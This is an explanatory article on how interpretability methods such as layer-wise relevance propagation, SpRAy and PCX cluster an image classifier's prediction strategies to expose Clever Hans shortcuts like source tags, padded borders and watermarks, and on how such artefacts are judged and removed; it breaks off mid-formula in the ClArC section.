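# Clustering a classifier's prediction strategies and judging which are undesirable

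## What a prediction strategy is and how it can be measured

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "car". Its developers don't write its rules by hand but use a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the known labels of many pictures. Training depends only on whether the answers match, so the classifier can label two pictures correctly using different features. It may label one photo "horse" because of the horse and another because of a source tag, a line of text in the corner that gives the photo's origin. A *prediction strategy* is the combination of features that a classifier relies on for a group of inputs.

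Several methods try to sort inputs by strategy in roughly the same way. A researcher records how the network handled each input, an algorithm groups inputs with similar records, and a person looks at a typical example from each group and judges the strategy behind it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which forms the groups by spectral clustering. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which instead fits a mixture of Gaussians, or bell-shaped clouds of points, to the records of each class.

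The reason for this extra work is that a classifier can score well on a test while using a bad strategy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test pictures often contain the same misleading regularities as the training pictures. A classifier that relies on these regularities keeps scoring well until someone uses it on pictures that lack them.

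### The horse behind the name

A *spurious feature*, or confounder, is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a valid basis for predicting it. A strategy that gives right answers by relying on such a feature is a *Clever Hans strategy*, named after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

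The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests. *Clever Hans* describes 102 trials in which the horse wore large blinders. In 56 of them Hans could see the questioner, and 89% of his answers were right. In 35 he could not, and only two answers (6%) were right. Pfungst could not tell which case applied in the other 11. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort does not explain the failures. He was responding to the questioners' posture. They unknowingly bent slightly forward after setting the problem and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst also reports that the answers went wrong when questioners suppressed the movement, and that anyone who knew the signs could make the horse respond at will.

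The commission had watched the same performances and missed the cue. Pfungst found it by closely watching the questioners' heads, but the blinders make his account convincing, because when they blocked the cue, the ability disappeared. Work on classifiers uses similar kinds of evidence. The scores described below are like Pfungst's observations. Cutting a suspected feature out of a picture and running the classifier again is like using the blinders, and it is the stronger test.

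### Layers, activations and concepts

Most of the classifiers at issue are neural networks, which compute their answer in layers. The first layer holds the pixel values. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the outputs of the units before it by learned weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols,

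$$a_j = g\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

The number $a_j$ is the unit's *activation* for that input. The last layer has one output per label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest output. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, and later layers to more complex shapes and whole objects.

A high activation shows that a unit has detected something, but not what it has detected. Dreyer and colleagues treat each unit in a chosen layer as a *concept*, though a concept can also be a direction, which is a fixed combination of several units. They illustrate each concept with example images in which the unit mattered most, and mark the important region. For a picture of a flamingo, the concepts might be "feather", "red colour" and "water". A person chooses these names by looking at the examples and guessing what they have in common, and the network has no mechanism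 for correcting a wrong guess.

### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

An *attribution*, or relevance, is a score for how much an input feature or an internal unit contributed to one particular output. In a network with a single layer of weights, this is easy to work out, since each unit adds its activation times its weight to the output. It is harder in a network with more layers, where a pixel affects the output only through many intermediate units. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for this problem in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, to the pixels.

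The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}.$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ fed into unit $j$ when the network computed its answer. Each unit $j$ already has a relevance $R_j$ from the layer above, which the rule divides among the units that fed it, in proportion to $z_{ij}$. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives.

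Suppose a toy network's last hidden layer has three units, which people have named "saddle", "grass" and "tag", and that their weights to the "horse" output are 2, 0 and 3. If a picture gives them activations of 4, 9 and 0, the horse score is 4 × 2 + 9 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 8. All of it came through the saddle unit, so that unit gets a relevance of 8 and the others get 0. Suppose also that, one layer further down, a unit that responds to leather texture contributed 3 of the saddle unit's activation of 4, and a unit that responds to curved edges contributed 1. The rule splits the 8 in the same ratio, so the leather unit gets 6 and the edge unit gets 2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap of where in the image the score came from. SpRAy groups such heatmaps, while PCX stops the backward pass at an inner layer and groups the relevances of the concepts there.

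The total stays at 8 all the way down. This is the *conservation property*: the relevances in every layer add up to the output score,

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p,$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. In practice it holds only approximately. If the saddle unit had received 2 from leather, 1 from edges and 1 from its bias, and the denominator included the bias as it does in one of Bach and colleagues' formulas, then 4 and 2 would pass down and the remaining 2 would stay with the bias. A second leak comes from a small constant that they add to the denominator, because a sum close to zero would otherwise produce enormous scores.

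Conservation alone does not ensure that relevances reflect what each feature contributed, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample. If one feature contributes +5 to a score of 2 and another contributes −3, relevances of 5 and −3 satisfy conservation. So do 1.25 and 0.75, which divide the score in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. But the second division makes the feature that lowered the score appear to support the label. LRP is therefore a family of rules from which researchers choose. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different models, and sometimes for different layers of the same model. Any grouping based on the relevances depends on the rules chosen.

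In an early check on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues tested whether relevance scores track what a network uses. They took about 2,000 threes and fours and inverted pixels that lay outside the pen strokes but had high relevance, such as those in the blank gap at the top of an open "4". The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly. This check has the same form as the blinder test and is good evidence for a small network and a simple task, but the result may not hold for large networks and photographs.

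### Why activations and attributions group inputs differently

A *strategy cluster* is a group of inputs whose activations or attributions are similar, which usually means that the distance between their lists of numbers is small. The researcher's choice of which list to give the algorithm can determine the clusters. Here is the toy network again, with three pictures that it labels "horse".

| Image | Activations (saddle, grass, tag) | Relevances for "horse" | Score |
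|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 9, 0) | (8, 0, 0) | 8 |
| 2 | (4, 1, 0) | (8, 0, 0) | 8 |
| 3 | (0, 9, 3) | (0, 0, 9) | 9 |

By activation, images 1 and 3 are the closest pair. They differ by 4 on saddle and 3 on tag, a distance of 5, while images 1 and 2 differ by 8 on grass. An algorithm that had to form two groups would therefore put the two grassy pictures together and leave image 2 by itself. By relevance, images 1 and 2 are identical and image 3 is about 12 away. The grass unit fires strongly in two of the pictures, so it dominates the grouping by activation, but it has no effect on the horse score in any of them, so it doesn't affect the grouping by relevance.

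Dreyer and colleagues cluster relevances because these show which features the model used, whereas activations show only which features are present. Defining a strategy by the features the model used seems right. The example sets the grass unit's weight to exactly zero for simplicity, but in a real network the unit would keep some small relevance.

Relevance also depends on the output, so a strategy is always a strategy for a particular label. If the toy network has a second output, "pasture", with weights 0, 1 and 0, the three images' relevances for it are (0, 9, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 9, 0), and images 1 and 3 become the identical pair. The measure of distance matters too. A picture with twice as much saddle has relevances of (16, 0, 0) for the first output and lies 8 away from image 1, although the network handled both in the same way. Cosine similarity treats them as identical because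 it compares the proportions of two lists and ignores their overall size. Activations still have the practical advantage that a researcher can read them directly from the network without choosing a propagation rule.

Kage and Andreadis (2021) show in *Class Introspection* that clustering attributions can reveal subgroups that clustering the raw images misses. They gave the handwritten digits 1 and 8 a single shared label, trained a network on the result, and then tried to recover the two digits from the merged class. Clustering attribution scores, computed with a method called SHAP, produced two clear groups, while clustering the pixels did not separate the digits. The pixels were enough to separate another pair, 0 and 1, and Kage and Andreadis concede that merged digits are an unusually obvious kind of hidden structure. They also list as a limitation that the method works less well if the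 network never learned to tell the subgroups apart. This matters less for studying strategies, because a difference that the network ignores is not a difference in strategy.

The centre of a strategy cluster is its *prototype*. In PCX, the prototype is an average list of relevances. Usually no real picture has exactly those values, so people see the closest real example instead. They judge a group of perhaps hundreds of inputs from a few of its members.

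### Error groups and networks with built-in prototypes

Strategy clusters are easy to confuse with the output of *slice discovery*, which looks for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. A model underperforms on a slice if its accuracy, or another measure of success $\ell$, is lower inside the slice than outside it by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$:

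$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S=0] - \epsilon.$$

The Domino method finds candidate slices using the classifier's predictions, the true labels, and a representation of each image computed by a separate model trained on images and text. It does not use the classifier's internal workings.

In their own leading example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have relied on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The models make errors on patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, and slice discovery would ideally return that group. The models use the Clever Hans strategy on X-rays that do show a drain, where most of their answers may be correct. A strategy cluster could contain both those correct answers and the false alarms on healthy lungs with drains, because the model treated them alike. If every collapsed lung in a dataset came with a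 drain and no healthy lung did, the model would make no errors and slice discovery would find nothing, but the model would rely on drains just as much. Lapuschkin and colleagues claim this advantage for SpRAy, which can separate behaviours even when the predictions look the same. Slice discovery also needs labelled data, as the definition in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes explicit, while attributions for a predicted label do not require the true one.

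The word "prototype" causes a different confusion. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces ProtoPNet, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. The network converts the picture into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and measures how similar each patch is to each prototype, with ten prototypes per species. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the matches with weights. In one example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Training pulls patches towards the prototypes of their own species and away from the rest, and a further step replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training picture.

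These prototypes are part of the network. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, describes ProtoPNet's predictions as based solely on comparisons with them, so deleting one can change the predictions. A strategy cluster's prototype instead represents a whole way of handling an input. A researcher calculates it after training, so deleting it does not change the network.

Chen and colleagues use this contrast to argue that explanations fitted to a finished network do not show how it actually reaches its decisions. As stated, this objection is too strong against LRP, because LRP works with the network's own activations and weights. It is more convincing against the clusters, which reduce thousands of calculations to a handful of groups using settings that a researcher chose. Researchers have to test case by case whether the groups still correspond to anything the network does.

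### When "undesirable" is the correct label

A person is right to call a cluster's strategy undesirable only if the cluster contains a single strategy, the person has identified the feature the classifier uses, and a stated standard makes that feature unacceptable for the intended use. Each condition can fail separately, and a person can be confident in the judgment without noticing that one has failed.

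A cluster that mixes strategies can mislead a viewer. In the toy network, grouping by activation put image 1, which the network recognised by the saddle, together with image 3, which it recognised by the tag. Someone who saw only image 1 would approve the whole cluster and miss the tag, while someone who saw only image 3 would reject the good prediction for image 1 as well. Splitting one strategy across two clusters does less harm, because a viewer can still reach the same verdict on each.

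Even in a pure cluster, it is hard to identify the feature the network uses, because a heatmap shows only which part of the image influenced the prediction. If it highlights a saddle, the network may be responding to the saddle's outline, its brown colour or its leather texture, and each of these strategies would fail on different pictures. The viewer has to infer the feature, and usually picks the one that seems most natural to a human. A viewer can therefore be right to reject a cluster's strategy as a Clever Hans strategy but name the wrong feature, in which case removing that feature may not repair the model.

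No clustering method supplies the standard for judging which strategies are undesirable. Kage and Andreadis say that the clusters don't show which subgroups are intentional, so a human has to decide. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly say that a recurring pattern found by SpRAy may be a meaningful part of the object or something that merely occurs alongside it. They add that linking horses with source tags is entirely valid within the world a flawed dataset presents. The strategy becomes a fault once the classifier has to handle horses outside that dataset.

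Whether a strategy is undesirable depends on how the program is used. Lapuschkin and colleagues analyzed a program that learned to play a pinball video game. It ignored the flippers and scored by repeatedly nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid a penalty. They consider this fine in the video game but expect that it would soon end the game on a physical machine, which tilts after a few strong movements. Using a chest drain to identify a collapsed lung can also be acceptable or not, depending on the program's purpose. A drain is decent evidence that a doctor had already found a collapsed lung, which helps a program sort old X-rays by diagnosis, but it is useless for screening new arrivals at a hospital because the patients who most need the diagnosis have not been treated yet.

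## A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The horse photos with a source tag come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photos of 20 kinds of object that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photos have a copyright line at the bottom or bottom left, because they came from one online collection of horse pictures. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) used heatmaps to find that one classifier was recognising horses by this tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy three years later, they could therefore use the horse photos to test whether it recovered a flaw they already knew about. With SpRAy, they also found a flaw in the aeroplane class that they had missed in 2016.

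### Two classifiers with almost the same score

The classifier that used the tag is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than today's neural networks. It describes the edges in many small overlapping patches of a photo and compares each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch learned from the training photos. It summarises the comparisons in eight lists of numbers, one for the whole photo, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for "horse".

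The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and then on PASCAL VOC photos. They measured both by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photos with horses above photos without them. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% on horses, close to the network's 81.60%, although the network was well ahead on most other classes (for sheep, 74.04% against 49.58%). In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was concentrated in the corner with the tag. Someone who read only the scores might have concluded that the older classifier was unusually good at horses.

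Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier describes each quarter of the photo separately, so a tag that keeps appearing in the lower left gets its own numbers, and training can give those numbers large weights. The network had learned from ImageNet's many animal photos, including zebras and sorrel horses, so it could already recognise horse shapes. Both reasons are plausible, but the classifiers differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate the two explanations.

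### From heatmaps to a graph

SpRAy analyzes one class at a time, or one recorded game for the pinball program. For horses, it first computes an LRP heatmap for the label "horse" for each horse photo in the test set. The heatmaps vary in size and shape because the photos do, so SpRAy then lays a 20 × 20 grid over each one and adds up the relevance inside each cell, which gives a list of 400 numbers for each photo.

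The third step links each heatmap to the ones most like it:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } j, \text{ or } j \text{ among those of } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of photos, which is about 6 for a class of 300. The result is a graph, a set of points joined by links. If $W$ is the table of all the $w_{ij}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's number of links, the *graph Laplacian* and its normalised version are

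$$L = D - W, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2} L\, D^{-1/2}.$$

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves. Give each heatmap $i$ any number $f_i$, and

$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared differences across all the links, so it is zero only when linked heatmaps are assigned the same number. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece can have its own number and the sum is still zero. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list $f$ that $L$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. When the squared entries of an eigenvector add up to 1, the right-hand side equals $\lambda$. $L$ therefore has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has separate pieces. The same is true of $L_{\text{sym}}$, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used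 because it allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of photos.

Suppose six heatmaps form two triangles, with each heatmap linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{sym}}$ are then 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, with one zero for each triangle. Adding a single link between the triangles changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. Only one zero remains because the graph is now connected, but the second eigenvalue is still small and the third is much larger. The difference between consecutive eigenvalues, $|\lambda_{i+1} - \lambda_i|$, is called an *eigengap*. Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so the fourth step is to look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a large eigengap, and to take the number of those near-zero eigenvalues as the number of groups.

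The eigenvectors show which heatmap belongs to which group. In the example with the added link, the second eigenvector has positive entries for one triangle and negative entries for the other. An algorithm such as k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, can then divide the heatmaps by their entries in the first few eigenvectors.

Finally, t-SNE plots each heatmap as a point in two dimensions, with similar heatmaps close together, and a person looks at the groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the distances for this plot from the same table $W$ they used for the clustering. The groups in the plot matched the clusters well, but this is weak confirmation, because a poor choice of links would distort both in the same way.

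### Why a gap does not count strategies

Von Luxburg tested the eigengap on 200 points drawn from four bell curves. When the curves were far apart, the first four eigenvalues were close to zero and a clear gap separated them from the fifth. As she widened the curves until they overlapped, the gap shrank and then disappeared, although the points still came from four curves. A missing gap is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has only one strategy.

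A large gap is more informative. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) explains that when the gap is large, small changes to the graph barely affect the space that the leading eigenvectors span, so the grouping should stay much the same. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) further supports the rule by proving that spectral clustering works under weaker assumptions than most earlier analyses needed. That proof assumes clusters of almost equal size, so it may not apply to a small group of tagged photos beside a large main group.

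These results describe the graph, which depends on the analyst's settings. Von Luxburg warns that spectral clustering can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built, and says that none of her rules of thumb for building it has a firm theoretical basis. If $k$ is too small, for example, the graph breaks into pieces and the algorithm returns the pieces as clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues took their settings from her tutorial, though she prefers the normalised Laplacian $D^{-1}L$ to the one they used, $L_{\text{sym}}$. The difference probably matters little, because the two versions have the same eigenvalues and her objection to $L_{\text{sym}}$ concerns points with very few links, while every heatmap here has at least $k$ links.

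Even a perfectly reliable gap would only count groups of similar heatmaps, which need not correspond to strategies. If a classifier used the same spurious feature in the same place in every photo of a class, the heatmaps would form one group without a gap. The Fisher vector classifier came close to this with boats, because it relied on the water in almost all the photos. SpRAy still flagged the class, but only because of one or two loosely attached subgroups. The same classifier relied on empty background in aeroplane photos, especially at the top left. The researchers noticed this in the t-SNE plot and say it was less apparent in the eigenvalues.

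### Four clusters of horse photos

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found gaps after both the third and the fourth eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are thus compatible with three groups or four, and the researchers reported four:

- photos in which the relevance lies on a horse and rider
- portrait photos in which it lies on the source tag
- landscape photos in which it lies on the source tag
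- photos in which it lies on wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding competition, a strategy whose acceptability is open to dispute.

When the same analysis was run on the photos themselves and on the network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue in both cases, which suggests a single connected cloud. The photos were arranged by composition and colour, and the tag did not stand out. Since the photos alone did not produce the tag clusters, those clusters probably reflect how the Fisher vector classifier handled the photos.

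Someone who knew nothing about the tag could also have picked out the horse class from the eigenvalues. The researchers ranked all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, which is low when a class nearly splits in two. Horses came first for the Fisher vector classifier, but fourth for the raw photos and sixth for the network.

The source tag fills two clusters because the heatmaps record position. Suppose a tag is 96 pixels wide. In a landscape photo 480 pixels wide, it covers 4 of the grid's 20 columns, while in a portrait photo 320 pixels wide it covers 6 columns but fewer rows. The usual measure of distance also does not depend on how far relevance has moved. Two heatmaps that each have a relevance of 9 in a single cell are about 12.7 apart whether the two cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. The classifier was using the same tag in both kinds of photo, so the four clusters contain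 at most three strategies.

The split does little harm here, though someone who sees only one of the tag clusters would underestimate the problem. Recording position can also put different strategies in the same cluster. If some photos had a tag in the lower left and others had a patch of grass there, their heatmaps could be nearly identical.

### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

The clusters show that the Fisher vector classifier's relevance often falls on the tag. To test whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited photos. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the tag's corner vanished, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's answer or heatmap.

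They then tried the reverse, adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it found one after they pasted in the tag.

These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters, just as the blinders were stronger evidence than watching the questioners. A cluster depends on the LRP rule, the grid, the links and the name someone gives it, whereas testing an edit only requires changing one part of a photo and comparing the classifier's answers before and after. The two edits also support each other. Removing the tag shows that the classifier needed it to recognise a real horse. That result alone might mean the editing had damaged the photo, although the network's steady answer makes this unlikely. Pasting the tag onto the car shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" when there is no horse.

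The published edits are individual examples, so they don't show how many photos in the two tag clusters would lose their label without the tag. The researchers also compared results on horse photos with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photos than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network's results.

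Comparing a classifier's performance on photos with and without an object can wrongly suggest that it relies on the object. Both classifiers did better on horse photos that contained a hurdle, but in the network's heatmaps, the relevance lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Photos with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that view was apparently easy for the network to classify. Editing only the object avoids this problem because the rest of the photo stays the same. The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier uses hurdles comes from heatmaps and group comparisons, not from edits, so it is weaker than the evidence about the tag.

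### Aeroplanes and the padded border

The neural network had looked sound on horses, but SpRAy revealed an unexpected strategy in its aeroplane class. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photo until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the missing space by repeating its edge pixels, and cropped the result to the central 227 × 227 pixels. A photo with sides in the ratio 4:3 shrinks to 256 × 192 and gets 32 extra rows at the top and at the bottom, of which about 17 at each end remain after cropping. In photos of aeroplanes in the air, these rows usually form smooth blue bands.

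The eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps had several unusually large gaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues looked more closely and found a small cluster in which the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. They say they had previously inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. The border relevance was present in individual heatmaps, but it is easier to recognise as a pattern when similar heatmaps appear side by side.

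The network could be responding to the border's blue colour, its lack of detail or something else. The researchers tested this by making the pictures square in other ways:

- filling the space with a mirror image of the photo
- cropping the photo to a square so that it needed no filling
- filling the space with sky blue, with one random colour, or with random noise.

All of these lowered the average "aeroplane" score for aeroplane photos. Noise lowered it the most. A single random colour lowered it less, which suggests that the network relies on the border having no detail. Sky blue lowered it less than a random colour did, so the colour matters as well. In two published examples, sky blue raised the score slightly.

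The researchers repeated the test on photos with no aeroplane. A plain border of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. The effect was larger in about 3,800 landscape photos, which need filling at the top and bottom, than in about 900 portrait photos, which need it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps, where the top and bottom borders had the most relevance.

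The padding tests cover far more photos than the published edits of the tag, and they distinguish between several possible explanations. Cropping is the hardest test to interpret because it also enlarges the aeroplane and removes part of the scene. The tests measure changes in the score but do not show how many labels would change. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the network does not mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes. The padding is therefore one part of a strategy that also uses the aeroplane, whereas removing the tag from a horse photo was enough to reverse the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

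### The researchers' part in the result

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's horse strategies "without any human interaction", but elsewhere they call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate. Software computed the heatmaps, links, eigenvalues and cluster labels. The researchers chose the LRP rules, the grid and the number of neighbours. They also decided which classes to examine more closely, looked at the photos in each cluster and designed the edits. For the horses, the algorithm returned groups of photos without descriptions, and a person interpreted one group as "detects a source tag in portrait photos".

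The researchers checked in two ways whether the clusters depend on the settings. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave the same qualitative results as the 20 × 20 grid. Weighting the links by distance, instead of counting each as 1, gave very similar results, with small differences in the eigenvalues. These checks are encouraging, but the researchers did not report how many photos stayed in the same cluster. They also did not measure whether the clusters would reappear with a different LRP rule, a different sample of photos or a newly trained classifier. They could not score the clusters for accuracy because nobody had a list of the strategies the classifier actually used on each photo.

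They also did not measure whether different people would interpret the clusters the same way. The people who named the horse clusters already knew about the tag, and no independent group looked at the same examples. People would probably agree about a line of text in the corner of a photo, but they might agree less about hurdles, which some would accept as reasonable evidence that a horse is nearby.

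## Searching ImageNet and text datasets for artefacts

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, few enough for a person to inspect heatmaps from each one. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures, so a person needs help deciding where to look. In *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022) extended SpRAy to rank classes by how likely they are to contain an artefact, which is a spurious feature left by the way someone made or collected the data, such as a watermark. They then used the pictures in a suspicious cluster to make the network ignore the artefact.

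### Comparing heatmaps when the artefact moves

SpRAy had split the horse photos' source tag into two clusters because its grid records where relevance falls. An early version of the preprint, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), addressed this problem with similarity measures based on the Wasserstein distance. This distance treats each heatmap as a pile of sand and asks how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other:

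$$W(p,q) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = q_j.$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the relevances in the cells of the two heatmaps, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two cells, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from one to the other. The formula gives 9 when a relevance of 9 moves to the neighbouring cell, and about 242 when it moves to the opposite corner of a 20 × 20 grid. The Euclidean distance between the heatmaps is 12.7 in both cases. The formula requires non-negative relevances with the same total in both heatmaps, so an analyst has to rescale the heatmaps first.

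The preprint went further and aimed for comparisons that stay the same when a heatmap is shifted, enlarged or rotated. Such comparisons would group the portrait and landscape tags together, but they would also ignore position where it matters, as with the padded border in the aeroplane photos. They also take a lot of computation, because a class of 1,300 pictures has about 844,000 pairs, each with its own minimisation problem. The 2022 article no longer lists the Wasserstein measures among its contributions.

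Clustering relevances at an inner layer of the network is another way to handle artefacts whose position varies between images. An inner layer of an image network usually contains many copies of each feature detector, one for each position in the picture. Adding up the relevance of all the copies shows how much the feature contributed, wherever it appeared. A tag in the lower left then looks similar to a tag in the lower right, but different from a patch of grass in the same corner, provided that different detectors respond to tags and grass. Anders and colleagues clustered relevances at inner layers for classes such as "laptop", "mountain bike" and "swimming trunks".

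They also kept the pixel heatmaps, which makes sense because a border or a stamp in a fixed place is easy to find in pixels, and a person can see immediately where it is. Relevances from an inner layer are better for finding an artefact that changes position or shape, but someone then has to work out from example pictures what each detector responds to.

### Ranking classes by how separable their clusters are

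Lapuschkin and colleagues had ranked classes by the second eigenvalue of the graph, which doesn't require any clusters. Anders and colleagues instead cluster each class first and then give it a score, τ, for how cleanly the clusters separate. The score follows the idea of Fisher's discriminant, which looks for the direction $u$ that maximises

$$J(u) = \frac{u^{\top} S_b\, u}{u^{\top} S_w\, u}.$$

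$S_b$ measures how far the cluster centres lie from the overall centre, and $S_w$ measures how far the members lie from their own cluster's centre. For example, six pictures might each be described by a single number. If one cluster has the values 0, 1 and 2 and the other has 8, 9 and 10, the ratio $S_b / S_w$ is 96 / 4 = 24. If the second cluster has 3, 4 and 5 instead, the ratio falls to 13.5 / 4, or about 3.4. The person starts with the classes that have the highest scores.

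To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues took the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 drawn at random. They used an ROC curve, which compares the share of artefact classes that each cut-off catches with the share of clean classes it wrongly flags. The 63 random classes are the most informative, because the other 40 come from the extremes of the ranking, where any score that works at all should do best. Including those 40 probably makes τ look better than it would on an ordinary sample.

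τ measures only how separate the clusters are. Laptops photographed open and closed might form two very distinct clusters without either being a fault. A low score also doesn't show that a class is free of artefacts, because τ, like the eigengap, can miss an artefact that appears in every picture.

The software can process far more than people can examine. Anders and several of the same colleagues later released their tools, and *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes the ImageNet analysis as covering millions of images. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), which reports a later search of ImageNet, calls the pipeline complex and objects that the analysis was limited to a few spurious features in a subset of 100 classes. Both descriptions can be true, because a computer can produce the heatmaps for a class unaided, but a person has to decide what the clusters mean.

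### Watermarks, collars and band-aids

In ImageNet, the search found a watermark in the "carton" class and pictures with rounded corners in the "stole" class (a stole is a kind of shawl). Both features are unrelated to the object and come from the websites and sellers that supplied the pictures, like the tag on the horse photos.

Anders and colleagues also examined two smaller datasets where mistakes could affect people more directly. A network trained to predict gender from the face photos in Adience reached 94.02% accuracy, but some of its relevance fell on shirt collars. ISIC 2019 contains about 25,000 photos of skin lesions with eight diagnoses, and the network trained on it reached 82.15% accuracy. In one cluster, the relevance lay on coloured band-aids beside harmless moles. If the network uses band-aids as evidence that a lesion is harmless, it could miss a melanoma next to one. Later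 work on skin lesions examines this danger in more detail.

The collar is the least clear-cut of these artefacts. Clothing carries some information about gender in the photos, but a program meant to recognise faces shouldn't need it, and one that relied on collars would fail more often on women who wear collared shirts. The band-aid is easier to reject because it isn't a sign of what a lesion is.

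A cluster of watermark heatmaps is weaker evidence than it appears that a network relies on watermarks. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on three kinds of data: pictures in which a watermark predicted the label, pictures in which it did not, and pictures without watermarks. In an example picture of a dog, the watermark stood out in the heatmaps of all five attribution methods, whichever data the network was trained on. It was also the strongest shared pattern across all the watermarked test pictures. For some methods, including one version of LRP, that pattern resembled the output of a simple edge filter, which does not depend on the network. SpRAy could therefore find a distinct watermark cluster in a network that never learned to use watermarks.

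This does not always happen, as the PASCAL VOC network's horse heatmaps showed. But the 2026 result is a good reason to cut out the watermark and rerun the network before calling a watermark cluster a Clever Hans strategy.

### Class Artifact Compensation

Once a person has decided that a cluster shows an artefact, its pictures can serve as training data for repairing the classifier. Anders and colleagues call their repair methods Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). They first gather pictures with and without the artefact and record their activations at one layer of the network. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and use the direction in which it separates them, scaled to length 1, as the artefact's direction, $v$.

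Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact along this direction while the network goes through some further training. Pictures with all kinds of labels now contain it, so it no longer helps to predict any of them, and the network has a reason to stop using it. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artefact instead. It replaces each picture's activations $x$ with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^{\top})\,x + vv^{\top} z,$$

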